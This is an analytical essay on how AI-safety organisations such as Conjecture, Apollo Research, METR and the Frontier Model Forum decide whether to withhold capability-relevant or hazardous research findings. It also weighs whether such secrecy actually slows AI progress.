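Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has the most cautious default of the newer organisations. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), every new project starts at the highest privacy level, and anyone who wants to lower it has to make the case. Apollo then decides how widely to share the work based on the project's security needs and whether the benefits outweigh the risks, a practice it calls "differential publishing".

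At Apollo, the flattery study would start out restricted even if nobody could see how it might improve training. Conjecture's written default was narrower, since it applied only to projects that could conceivably advance capabilities. The difference may be small in practice, because most research on language models fits that description.

Apollo also runs an experiment only if it first judges that the benefits clearly outweigh the harms. This can prevent a hazardous finding from being made, which no publication rule can do. But nobody studying flattery would have predicted the idle examples, so that study would probably have passed such a check.

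Apollo's norms cover research that could "pose some risks" if certain parties got hold of it, and don't single out faster AI progress as a risk. Apollo did not publish how many privacy levels it has or who may lower a level.

The idea of differential publishing is older than the norms. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, which Apollo's founder co-wrote, argued that the answer depends on how much a result helps alignment compared with how much it could help capabilities. The post recommended widely publishing work with little potential to advance capabilities, and at first sharing work with high potential only with a few trusted people and organisations.

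Apollo Research has also withheld information in practice. In a hiring post, it told applicants that it was pursuing a new approach to interpretability that it was not discussing publicly "due to potential infohazard concerns", but that the daily work would resemble well-known public projects. Applicants needed to know this much, but Apollo was also telling everyone else that it thought it had found something. By Conjecture's reasoning about attention, that is a small hint about where to look. The hint was probably harmless, since interpretability is a large field and Apollo did not describe the approach.

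In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) explained its change from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. The new company paid the nonprofit for its intellectual property at a price based on an outside valuation. Unpublished research can make such property more valuable, so Apollo now has both a commercial and a safety reason for secrecy, as Conjecture did.

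Apollo also created seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. A mission director could check whether Apollo restricts a project for safety or for profit, though the announcement did not assign him that task.

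### METR protects other people's secrets

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers might lose control of their systems, often gets access to models before their release. Companies would not give it this access if they expected leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, ranging from public to siloed inside the organisation.

METR's strictest confidentiality level covers unreleased models. Only the researchers who work on an evaluation may see the model's answers. To reduce the risk of slips, everyone refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when talking to someone who knows which model it is. More of METR's staff can see its own methods and test tasks, and it eventually publishes much of this work.

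METR has worked out several practical problems that Conjecture left to individual judgement:

- Labels appear at the start of the names of documents and chat channels, so staff don't have to remember how sensitive each one is.
- Staff can't share a document externally unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing.
- New employees practise answering awkward questions in live mock interviews, and the policy includes standard answers.
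- Staff log slips and near misses, and review them afterwards.

The mock interviews resemble a 2022 suggestion from one of Conjecture's readers to rehearse approved statements. METR also warns staff about less obvious leaks, such as a company's name in a calendar entry that appears on the screen outside a meeting room. Confirming that METR does *not* have access to a model can also be a leak, because it helps a listener work out by elimination which models it can access.

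These rules would transfer easily to capability-relevant findings. For example, the idle-example project could have a codename and a labelled channel that only five people can open. But METR designed the rules for a different purpose, and its description includes no rule for its own findings that might speed up AI. METR says its mission is to "discover and publish evidence" about AI capabilities and risks, so a strong presumption of secrecy would defeat much of that mission.

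METR's researchers have considered whether their measurements encourage companies to race. One of them, discussing METR's chart of the length of tasks AI agents can complete, mentioned choices METR has made that might reduce this pressure, such as not publishing a leaderboard and not colouring the models on the chart by company. The information remains public but is less useful for boasting.

When METR withholds part of a report, it sometimes describes what is missing. After a reader asked about its evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions. They covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He added that none of them affected METR's conclusions, though readers can't verify that.

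METR has been similarly open about security. In August 2026, it reported that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed the attackers had reached no sensitive information in either incident.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers for biology

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, has written a graded scheme for another hazard, which is that an AI system could help someone create or spread a biological weapon. Developers test their models for this risk and have to decide how much of the results to publish.

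The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the contents of a test report into three tiers:

1. Public: the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations.
2. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers: detailed methods, and full accounts of how an attacker might cause harm.
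3. Private: specific weaknesses in a model, the data used to train it for biology, and private test sets.

Suppose a company finds that its model can help people fix failed virology experiments. It can publish the overall result and a sample question with the virus's name removed. It can explain to trusted experts how an attacker might use this help. If a particular phrasing of a request gets past the model's safeguards, only the developer and others responsible for fixing the problem should learn it.

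Conjecture preferred to label a whole project, while the Forum labels each kind of information within it. The Forum's method allows researchers to release more of the harmless material, and it is easier to apply to reports on such tests because they have similar parts. Alignment projects have no standard contents to sort in advance.

A tier can also change with the results. If a company argues that its model can't do something dangerous, some experts want it to publish more, because others need to check the claim and there is less to hide. If the model passes a danger threshold, the company may publish little beyond the overall level of risk, so the public may get the least detail about the most dangerous models.

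Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish the methods they use to get the best performance out of a model during testing, but there was not enough consensus for the Forum to recommend this. It recommended sharing the methods with trusted networks, and suggested that developers might publish a rough outline, such as the hours they spent.

Private information about a weakness can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. A capability-relevant finding can't be fixed in the same way, since the idle-example trick, for instance, will save training time for as long as people train networks in a similar way. An organisation that wanted an end date for secrecy would have to base it on something else, such as another group publishing the same result.

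### What the 2023 review recommended

That is one of the proposals in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a 2023 review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues. It looks at how people in biology, cybersecurity, nuclear technology and AI research handle dangerous information, and makes recommendations for companies trying to build AGI.

One proposal was a review board with at least one member each from a company's technical safety, governance and security teams. The board would read important papers before publication and recommend releasing them, withholding them or removing certain details. Members could skip a full review if the abstract and a quick look at the paper showed no serious risk. At the publication rates of the time, only an estimated 3 to 10 decisions would need a full review.

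The model for this was a US advisory board on biosecurity. In 2011 it reviewed a paper by scientists who had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between mammals, and recommended removing important details of the method. Leading researchers then agreed to pause such work for a year. The board could not block the paper, and *Science* eventually published it, but the delay gave governments and researchers time to develop new safety standards.

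Unlike the biosecurity board's members, the members of a company's own board would work for the people who wanted to publish, and might fear retaliation if they objected. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged this problem. They let each company decide whether its board's decisions would be binding, and suggested that an outside organisation could run the boards in future.

They also drafted a questionnaire for researchers to fill in before a major release, but warned that it could create a false sense of safety if people filled it in as a formality. Researchers imagine that the release led to a catastrophe and explain what might have happened. They also assess how far the work would help careless developers, and whether sharing it with a few selected safety researchers would bring most of the benefit. Roman Leventov had found little guidance of this kind in Conjecture's policy.

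The remaining proposal, "responsive release", works like this for the idle-example trick:

1. The team writes a paper, adds a short statement explaining why it is withholding it, and stores both in an encrypted archive with a timestamp.
2. If another group publishes the same finding, or one close enough, the team releases its paper and the statement.
3. If nobody has done so after a set period, the team may choose to publish anyway.

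The timestamp proves who found the trick first. Scientists have wanted this kind of proof for centuries. Robert Hooke first published his law of springs as an anagram so that he could claim credit later without revealing the law right away. The proposal lists some expected problems: the two groups would probably have to share the credit, someone would have to judge whether two findings were similar enough, and useful safety results might come out late. It also suggests letting researchers appeal if publication would do more good than harm.

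Responsive release also conflicts with one of Conjecture's worries. If the first team releases its work after another group publishes the same trick, readers learn that two groups found it independently, which makes it look more reliable. Conjecture treated even its own use of a published technique as a presumptive infohazard for similar reasons. Waiting a while after the other group's paper would reduce this effect, because by then most people who could use the trick would know about it.

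Wasil and colleagues left rules for sharing information inside a company to future research, and mentioned Conjecture's policy as an early attempt. They illustrated the need for such rules with a calculation in which each employee has a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret. They put the chance of a leak among 100 people at 60%, but that is the chance that nobody leaks, and the correct figure is 39%. Their figure of 92% for 500 people is right.

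They also described the Traffic Light Protocol, which cybersecurity teams use to mark how widely a recipient may share information. Information marked white may go to anyone, green to trusted contacts, amber only to people who need it, and red to nobody else. Conjecture hoped that alignment organisations would adopt common labels so that they could talk freely, and they could have borrowed the ones cybersecurity already had.

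### Which recommendations organisations adopted

None of the policies described here adopts the whole package. Anthropic has a formal review procedure and Resolution promises a dual-use review, but neither has said whether safety, governance and security staff all take part. Conjecture planned to consult outside reviewers, who would have been more independent than the proposed board.

No organisation here has published a questionnaire about the effects of a release. Conjecture's four questions for a new project are mostly about what the information is and who knows it. Apollo weighs the risks before each experiment, which follows the paper's advice to think about hazards early, but it has not published the questions it asks.

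Responsive release has had the least influence. Conjecture's rules set no event or date for reviewing an old secret, and neither do the published statements of MIRI, Anthropic, Apollo or Resolution. The Forum's 12-month example comes closest, but it applies to weaknesses in a model.

In the table, "not stated" means only that the public text doesn't cover the point. An organisation may have an internal rule.

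| Organisation | Hazard covered | Default | Who decides | Outside review | Is the text public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, 2022 | Findings that bring AGI closer | Secret if a project could conceivably advance capabilities | Project members and the coordinator | Yes, before private work becomes public | Yes |
| MIRI, 2018 | Most results, hazardous or not | Internal | Not stated | Not stated | Announcement only |
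| Anthropic, 2023 | Faster capabilities progress | Case by case | Not stated | Not stated | No, only a brief description |
| Orthogonal, 2023 | Findings that advance capabilities | Unlisted or locked posts | Not stated | Not stated | One sentence |
| Timaeus, 2023 | Faster capabilities progress | Project by project | Not stated | Sought outside advice on the risk | Brief statements |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2025 | Biological misuse | Wider sharing only with high confidence that it is safe | Evaluators and developers | Not stated | Yes |
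| Apollo Research, 2025 | Research that is risky in the wrong hands | Highest privacy level | Not stated | Not stated | Summary |
| METR, 2026 | Leaks of confidential information | Depends on sensitivity | Not stated | Of security, not of publication | Summary with extracts |
| Resolution, 2026 | Dual-use findings | Publish openly and quickly | Not stated | Not stated | One sentence |

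## Was Conjecture's policy followed, and could outsiders tell?

Conjecture made its policy binding on staff and, according to its critics, withheld work because of it. Outsiders can't tell much more than that. They don't know how many projects were secret, whether anyone leaked one, or whether the proposed outside reviewers ever reviewed anything.

### Conjecture's own account

The main evidence from inside the company is its November 2022 retrospective, published almost four months after the policy. Leahy and colleagues wrote that the policy was binding on every employee. They covered the policy in one short paragraph and did not mention any breaches, quarterly reviews or releases that outsiders had approved.

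They were much more critical of the company's research, writing that most of it had made no meaningful progress on alignment and had revealed no new methods for making neural networks more interpretable. This candour makes their statement about the policy a little more credible. But a company can admit to weak research more easily than to a leak, because announcing a leak tells people there is something worth looking for.

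Leahy and colleagues also announced that Conjecture's teams would work in shorter cycles and publish more often, including work that was "sometimes even stupid". The teams had spent months on single projects and polished the results too much, partly to impress funders. Infohazardous information would still stay siloed.

Faster publishing is compatible with the policy, but it leaves less time to notice a hazard. If the flattery team writes up its results two weeks after starting, it may not yet have realised that its chart of training examples also shows which ones are idle. In April 2022, Leahy wanted each release to be a deliberate decision, made after time to think. He and his colleagues did not explain how they would publish faster and still take that time.

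The company was also moving into products through a separately branded arm called Lemma Labs. Leahy and colleagues repeated a commitment not to build models beyond the state of the art for these products. Outsiders can check this more easily than a promise about secrecy, because they can try the products. Conjecture released a transcription tool called Verbalize in early 2023. The company's critics thought the tool was no more powerful than open-source models such as Whisper, though they knew of no detailed test.

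Even if Conjecture kept this commitment, it could have leaked infohazards. For example, it could have used the idle-example trick to train a modest model cheaply while staying well behind the leading companies. An engineer could then have revealed the trick by explaining to a customer why the model had cost so little.

A commenter on the retrospective worried that even a harmless product could add to the hype about AI, or attract competitors by showing how profitable machine learning can be. The policy would not have prevented this, since all five of its presumptive infohazards concern ways of training networks faster.

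### What the record shows for each promise

| What Conjecture promised or required | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Discuss the policy every quarter in a meeting of the whole company | No published dates, minutes or list of changes |
| Write better guidelines for classifying projects after some months | None published; the later website copy omits the promise |
| Get outside approval before private work becomes public | Four possible reviewers named in July 2022, none confirmed |
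| Ask employees and interns to sign NDAs that repeat the policy | Conjecture's statement that it asks them to; no published wording or number of signatures |
| Write separate policies on security | Details withheld on purpose; the company was recruiting a security lead in November 2022 |
| Keep an access document for each secret or private project | None, because only project members can open it |

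The quarterly meetings were supposed to find unclear or contradictory rules, add rules that would make the policy safer, and review comments, which staff could leave on the document at any time. At least one meeting should have taken place before the retrospective, yet the later website copy contradicts itself about who succeeds Leahy as coordinator. A careful review of that text would probably have caught the contradiction. This is only weak evidence that the reviews lapsed, because employees may have used a different copy.

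Conjecture had good reasons to hide its access documents and security details. But without revealing any findings, it could have published the dates of its quarterly meetings, a blank copy of the NDA and the names of any reviewers who had agreed to serve. These omissions are hard to justify, since accountability was one of Conjecture's reasons for publishing the policy.

The number of secret projects is harder for outsiders to determine, because Conjecture wanted to keep it even from staff who didn't need to know it.

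### Did the published research break the rules?

Conjecture's best-known technical work from this period was in interpretability:

- **Polytopes.** A single neuron in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Conjecture's team divided the network's possible internal states into regions called polytopes, within each of which the network behaves like a simple linear function. They found that polytopes mixed unrelated things less than neurons did.
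- **Weight-matrix analysis.** A network stores much of what it has learned in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. The team used a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to break these tables into separate directions, and examined what each direction represented.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes the activity inside the first as a combination of a few features from a long list. Ideally, each feature has one clear meaning.

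All three are ways of understanding a trained network. None is code or a technique for training networks faster, and none reveals that Conjecture used such a technique or was interested in one. So four of the five presumptive infohazards don't apply.

The remaining one is a specific theory that leads to faster training, which is harder for outsiders to rule out because others may take years to find a use for a theory. It seems unlikely for polytopes, whose practical value Leahy and colleagues called negligible. Sparse autoencoders had much more influence. In *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026), Beren Millidge, Conjecture's former head of research, listed helping to start the boom in them among his achievements. Another alignment researcher knew several independent researchers who had changed direction because of Conjecture's work on sparse autoencoders and weight matrices. The posts clearly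 drew attention to new ideas, but the ideas were for understanding networks.

The published work therefore contains no obvious breach of the five examples, but that doesn't show whether Conjecture followed its procedure. Any project that "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress" was supposed to begin as secret, and interpretability can plausibly lead to such progress, as the Stanford group behind Hyena found. If Conjecture applied the rule literally, Leahy and every member of the sparse autoencoder project would have had to agree to move it from secret to private, and a strong majority of outside reviewers would then have had to approve publication. Or the project lead and Leahy could have decided at the start that the work was safe and labelled it public. Outsiders can't tell from the published post which of these happened.

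Outsiders also cannot learn anything about Conjecture's unpublished work from its posts, because a company may publish the same few posts whether it has withheld good results or found none. One commenter thought few of the posts met the expected standard, but could not tell whether the cause was Conjecture's restrictive information policies, ordinary startup problems or the difficulty of the research.

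### What Conjecture withheld about cognitive emulation

In February 2023 Conjecture announced cognitive emulation as its new main research direction. The announcement's summary, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, gave the goal as "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". A boundable system is one whose limits its designers can establish in advance. Conjecture hoped to build such systems by making them reason in human-like ways, so that people would not have to trust a good answer produced by an alien process.

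For example, a language model asked whether a contract is safe to sign may answer correctly without anyone being able to trace how it got there. A cognitive emulation might identify the obligations, compare each with the client's instructions and weigh the risks, much as a lawyer would. A person could check each step, and the designers would better understand what the system could not do.

The company's critics wrote in June 2023 that they could not properly evaluate the plan because Conjecture was withholding details under its infohazard policy. Readers had asked for:

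- a concrete research path;
- the strategic assumptions behind the plan;
- enough detail to judge whether it could work.

Conjecture had not answered them by then, according to the critics.

The policy could justify withholding some of this. A research path might reveal a method that makes AI systems reason more reliably, which would also make them more capable. Such a method would fall within the policy's general scope but match none of its five examples. If Conjecture withheld the path for this reason, it read the policy more broadly than the examples suggest.

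The policy gives much less support for withholding the strategic assumptions. Conjecture could have said how soon it expected AGI, or why other developers would accept a more limited system, without describing a technique. It may not have had time to reply, or may not have had good answers. Readers could not tell whether one of these was the reason or whether there was a real infohazard.

The critics suggested that Conjecture share more technical detail unless it had a concrete hazard in mind, and in that case show the plan to a small group of trusted researchers. Conjecture had already proposed such a group for publication decisions. Its members could have said publicly whether the secrecy seemed reasonable and whether the plan was promising, without explaining how the plan worked.

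Conjecture later described some of this direction in public. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) set out the company's plans for 2025 and beyond. Conjecture's *Tactics* advertised a product of that name as "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation" and promised that users could review every step of a process. Outsiders can't tell whether the product used work that had once been secret. If it did, the company should have obtained outside approval before describing that work to possible partners.

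### Could Conjecture simply drop the policy?

The critics objected to how much power the policy gave Leahy. They also argued that nothing outside the company prevented it from dropping the policy. As far as they knew, either Leahy, as chief executive, or a majority of the owners could overturn it. They added in a comment that the policy was not legally binding.

Critics expected commercial pressure to test Conjecture's policy. The founders held most of the voting shares, but venture capitalists owned about a third of the company, and the critics thought many of these investors had little interest in alignment. A company that needs more money has a reason to show investors what it can do, and a faster way to train models would impress them.

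Conjecture asked employees to sign NDAs repeating the policy, so it could probably take legal action against an engineer who had signed one and then posted the idle-example trick online. But nothing in the published policy would give an outsider the right to stop Conjecture itself from publishing the trick.

The critics also pointed to Leahy's changing positions on releasing language models:

- **July 2019:** As a student, he released the code for training his own version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model, along with some smaller trained models. He planned to release the full-size model too, but others persuaded him not to.
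- **November 2019:** He released the full-size model a week after OpenAI released its own.
- **June 2021:** As part of EleutherAI, he argued that releasing large models would help alignment research.
- **February 2022:** EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B.
- **July 2022:** Conjecture published a policy that the critics considered among the most restrictive at any AI company, and stricter than they would have recommended.

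This is a reasonable argument for not relying on one person's current opinion. But Leahy's positions were more consistent than the list suggests. He said that EleutherAI would not have released a model that surpassed the state of the art, and he held back his full-size GPT-2 until OpenAI had released the original. The training code from July 2019 fits this pattern less well, because people with enough computing power but little engineering skill could have used it to train larger models. His full-size model was weaker than even the smallest GPT-2, and he publicly admitted his mistakes in evaluating it. All but the last of these events happened before the policy existed, so they can't show that he broke it.

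As a remedy, the critics proposed "springing governance", in which Conjecture would change its charter to give an independent board voting control after a specific event, such as the company reaching a certain valuation or AGI appearing imminent. One commenter doubted that this would make the company more robust and wanted the critics to justify the claim. Once in control, the board could prevent the founders from repealing the policy, but it would not learn about everyday breaches unless it also had access to the secret projects.

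### What changed in the website copy

Conjecture changed the published text of its policy but did not weaken the main rules. The later version on its website is still dated July 2022 and has no list of changes, so readers can't tell when the company edited it or whether a quarterly review prompted the edits.

| Part of the policy | July 2022 post | Later website copy |
|---|---|---|
| "Shame on us if we break this principle" | Included in the preface | Gone, with the rest of the preface |
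| Promise of better classification guidelines | Included | Gone, with no guidelines in its place |
| Possible outside reviewers | Four names | No names |
| Redwood Research as an example of a group that might know a private project | Included | Replaced by a general reference to alignment groups |
| Advice to staff, including two named confidants | Included | Gone |
| Five presumptive infohazards, three disclosure levels, unanimous agreement | Included | Unchanged |
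| Quarterly review and dismissal for deliberate leaks | Included | Unchanged |

Most of the edits look like an attempt to shorten a forum post for a company website. They remove several statements that outsiders could have held Conjecture to, though they don't make it easier to release a finding. The copy still offers special leniency during the policy's "first few months", which suggests nobody edited it very closely.

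### Conjecture's reply and its defenders

Conjecture's leaders called the critics' post "a hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They said that it contained inaccuracies and that it criticised outdated strategies. They agreed that the company's research output had been weak, but did not address whether Leahy or the owners could overturn the infohazard policy.

Conjecture also said that most of the post came from discussions in August 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker, and about 15 regrantors, who distribute money on a funder's behalf. It described these discussions as a deeper audit than almost any other alignment organisation had undergone, and offered to publish them if the other participants agreed. The critics replied that more than 90% of the post came from public information and their own impressions. They removed a few details and encouraged Conjecture to publish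 its past plans.

These discussions may have given funders a good understanding of Conjecture's strategy, but they were a poor way to test whether Conjecture followed its policy. Testing that would require comparing access documents with what people actually knew and reading the records of past releases. Conjecture did not claim that the funders had done this.

Conjecture also believed that someone had breached confidentiality, either by leaking the discussions to the critics or by taking part in them and using what they learned. If so, a group that Conjecture trusted failed to keep a confidence for a year, even though the company believed that people in a small field would worry about their reputations. The information concerned the company's plans, so this would not have breached the infohazard policy. Conjecture learned of the suspected leak because the critics sent it a draft of their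 post before publishing, whereas a competitor that heard about a faster training method would have no reason to tell the company.

One alignment researcher, who had never worked at Conjecture but had talked to current and former staff, thought the critics were far too confident. The researcher thought the investors were fairly sympathetic for venture capitalists, and had heard that Leahy told them directly that he wanted to reduce the risk of human extinction. Another commenter replied that it was reasonable to assume venture capitalists wanted profits unless shown otherwise. The critics had heard from several sources that Conjecture emphasised products when talking to investors. Neither side could share all its evidence, so readers had to decide which side's unnamed sources to trust.

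The same researcher defended Conjecture's habit of publishing preliminary results, arguing that it let others criticise the work earlier. After some discussion, the researcher accepted that the critics' recommendation against working at Conjecture was appropriate, but would have worded it differently. In defending Conjecture, the researcher discussed its investors and research but gave no evidence that staff followed the infohazard policy.

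### What happens to secrets when a company closes

Leahy was chief executive until 2026. That March, he announced that Conjecture was winding down and became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. He had previously advised the group.

Under the July 2022 policy, Gabriel Alfour was next in line as infohazard coordinator. The website version also gives an order of succession by job title. Neither version explains who would look after the access documents or decide about releases if Conjecture shut down and nobody held those jobs.

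The rules for release would also be hard to apply. If the idle-example trick were still secret and its five team members now worked for four organisations, moving it from secret to private would require every member and the coordinator to agree. The policy doesn't specify whether former employees still count as members. This problem began well before 2026, since many of the interpretability researchers, including Lee Sharkey, the sparse autoencoder post's lead author, left after the company turned to cognitive emulation.

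The penalties would also lose much of their effect. Conjecture can't dismiss someone who has already left, and an NDA deters people less if they doubt anyone will enforce it. A former team member would still have a reputation to protect, which may be the strongest remaining reason to stay silent.

A sale of Conjecture's code and research records would create another risk, because the buyer might also get the idle-example trick. The published policy does not require a buyer to keep the trick secret, and a buyer who trained large models would want to use it. Conjecture does not appear to have said publicly what it did with its secrets or who can release them now.

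### Why hearing of no leak proves little

No leak of a capability-relevant finding from Conjecture appears to be publicly known. Outsiders would expect this if nobody leaked anything, but also if most leaks never come to light.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Conjecture leaked a secret, and a 20% chance that any leak would become publicly known. Out of 100 companies like this, 50 would have leaked a secret, and the public would know about ten of them. Of the 90 companies with no known leak, 40 would have leaked a secret. Hearing of no leak therefore lowers the probability that Conjecture leaked one from 50% to 40/90, or about 44%.

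The probability that a secret has leaked, given that someone has heard of no leak, depends on how likely a leak seemed beforehand and on the chance that a leak would be discovered. In Conjecture's own example, each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, which makes the chance of a leak 23% among five people and 79% among 30. The table shows the updated probability for each of these starting points and for 50%.

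| Chance that a leak becomes known | Starting from 23% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 79% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 49% | 78% |
| 20% | 19% | 44% | 75% |
| 50% | 13% | 33% | 65% |
| 90% | 3% | 9% | 27% |

The chance that a leak would be discovered is unknown but probably low. If an engineer mentioned idle examples at a party and another company then began leaving them out of its training data, that company would probably keep quiet. If it published the method, readers would assume that its own researchers had thought of it. Even the five people on Conjecture's team might conclude that somebody else had found the method independently, which happens often in machine learning.

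Conjecture would also have a reason to keep quiet about a leak it discovered, because a public admission would draw attention to the idea, which the policy was meant to prevent. An honest company following its own rules might therefore say nothing, as would one protecting its reputation.

The lack of publicly known leaks is better evidence against frequent leaks than against a single one. If Conjecture had leaked five secrets, and each leak had an independent 20% chance of becoming known, the public would have had a 67% chance of hearing about at least one.

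## Does withholding findings slow AI capabilities, and what does it cost safety research?

Keeping the idle-example trick secret slows AI progress in a useful way only if four things are true:

1. The trick works on large models.
2. Leading companies would adopt it if they read about it.
3. They would not soon find it themselves.
4. The time gained does some good.

### What secrecy might gain

The following example uses invented numbers to combine these links. Suppose the trick has a 30% chance of working on large models and, if it works, a 50% chance that leading companies would adopt it. Suppose also that they would otherwise take a year to find it, and that using it speeds up overall AI progress by 3%. If they did adopt it, publishing would put AI ahead by 3% of a year, or about 11 days. Suppose only half of any delay is useful, because developers later catch up on some of the postponed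 work. The expected gain from secrecy is then 11 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.8 days.

The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Link | Main guess | Gain at a low value | Gain at a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it works on large models | 30% | 0.3 days at 10% | 1.6 days at 60% |
| Chance that companies would adopt it | 50% | 0.3 days at 20% | 1.5 days at 90% |
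| Time until they find it themselves | 1 year | 0.07 days at 1 month | 4.1 days at 5 years |
| Share of the delay that is useful | 50% | 0.2 days at 10% | 1.6 days at 100% |

The time until rediscovery matters most. The gain is 60 times as large if rediscovery takes five years as it is if rediscovery takes one month, and no other link changes the gain by more than a factor of ten. The ranges are guesses too, but the time until rediscovery would probably still matter most under most reasonable ranges, because it can be anything from weeks to decades.

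A gain of 0.8 days is small, but fifty such findings would add up to about 41 days. One forum commenter guessed that publication norms across the field could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%, but also found it reasonable to think the norms hardly matter.

How much withholding a technique slows AI capabilities also depends on who withholds it. If a nonprofit keeps it secret, nobody uses it, but a company that trains large models can hide it from rivals and still use it to speed up its own progress.

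### Would anyone use the idea?

Companies ignore most ideas they could read about. The alignment researcher who opposed using Millidge's test as a general rule thought an idea's effect depends on who presents it and how convincingly. An idea can get attention because the person presenting it is famous, controls research funding or explains things well, or because it comes with ready-to-run code.

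The same researcher thought the most hazardous AI work might be in theoretical neuroscience, by people building obscure models that do nothing impressive. A full understanding of the brain would show people how to build powerful AI, so each finding that contributes to it is a step towards powerful AI. But if nobody is paying attention to this work, hiding a single finding achieves little for now. Secrecy would matter more once somebody prominent began combining the findings.

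Chain of thought, or having a language model write out intermediate steps before it answers, shows how much a convincing demonstration matters. According to Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), people outside OpenAI came up with it several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI's staff had discussed it before they trained the model. It still did not spread widely at first, which Christiano attributed to limited access to GPT-3 and to the method not yet working very well.

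For the flattery team, this suggests that mentioning idle examples in an appendix would advance capabilities much less than publishing a graph of a 30% saving on a large model, with the code attached. Conjecture's list of presumptive infohazards includes both the technique and the code but doesn't rank them.

### Would others find it anyway?

Chain of thought was also rediscovered quickly. Even if OpenAI had kept its internal discussions perfectly secret, it would have gained two months at most.

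A more famous case is o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024 without publishing the training method. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 fairly closely at a fraction of the cost, according to Live Science's *Chinese researchers just built an open-source rival to ChatGPT in 2 months* (2025). DeepSeek also described how it had trained R1, so a method for training a similar model was public about four months after the o1 preview.

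People dispute whether DeepSeek developed R1 independently. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation, but Fortune (2025) reported that he did not describe the evidence. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* could not rule this out, but said other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that the training method worked well enough without OpenAI's outputs.

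OpenAI's secrecy failed quickly whether or not DeepSeek copied its outputs. If DeepSeek copied them, it got them from a product OpenAI was selling, and a policy about papers and conversations would not have stopped that. DeepSeek also knew that o1 existed and roughly what it could do. A small safety organisation's rivals would have no such hint about a technique nobody had mentioned, so R1 is weaker evidence about how long that technique would stay secret.

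Examples like these also make rediscovery look faster than it usually is. If a safety group has withheld a finding for six years and nobody else has discovered it, outsiders can't count it.

How long a finding stays secret probably depends on whether other people are asking the same question. The idle examples probably wouldn't stay secret for long, because every large developer wants cheaper training. A finding from a question that only alignment researchers ask could stay secret much longer.

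One commenter in a forum discussion argued that capabilities researchers won't necessarily get more out of a shared finding just because there are so many more of them, as some people worry. If there are already many easy ways to improve capabilities, one more adds little. Alignment researchers have few promising approaches, so a single good one could help them a great deal.

### Safety research that did speed up capabilities

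The most important example is probably reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers developed as an alignment technique. *On closed-door AI safety research* recounts how the technique then made chatbots possible as products, and how the money from those products paid for more capabilities research. It fits the situation Leahy described in 2022, where the safety result is itself the capability gain. Nobody knows how long companies would have taken to find another way to make language models follow instructions.

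The best-documented case is Anthropic's 2022 interpretability research on induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. If "Mrs Dalloway" appears on page one, an induction head helps the model predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". The researchers argued that this ability accounts for most of a model's capacity to learn from the text in its prompt.

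In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this idea to improve state space models, a rival to the transformer. A transformer compares every word with every other, so a text twice as long takes about four times the computation. A state space model keeps a running summary instead, so doubling the text only slightly more than doubles the computation. But state space models were worse at language, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

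Fu and colleagues tested small models on two artificial tasks. In one, based on induction heads, the model sees a marker followed by a symbol, then other symbols, then the marker again, and has to recall the symbol that followed the marker the first time. Two earlier state space designs got 35.6% and 6.8% right, where guessing would get 5%. A transformer-style model got 100%. Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs had trouble remembering what followed a particular event and comparing distant parts of a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both, and it also scored 100%.

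H3 improved ordinary language modelling too. The table gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. All the models had about 125 million parameters.

| Design | Alone | With two transformer-style layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces, an earlier design | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 20.6 | Not applicable |

Interpretability research clearly guided H3's design, but the benefit looks much smaller in the right-hand column. The older design, which had failed the induction task, did almost as well as H3 with two transformer-style layers added.

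The work continued with Hyena and then Mamba, a state space model that selects what to keep in memory. *Mamba* (2023) reports that the new layer, trained on an induction heads task with sequences of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), solved the task on sequences of more than a million. At first, one interpretability researcher could say that no capability gain credited to interpretability had lasted as models grew. After Mamba, the same researcher thought the argument that such advances would not improve leading models was "substantially weaker".

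By 2026 developers were using the design at scale. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an Nvidia model that combines Mamba layers with transformer-style attention. The model has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token.

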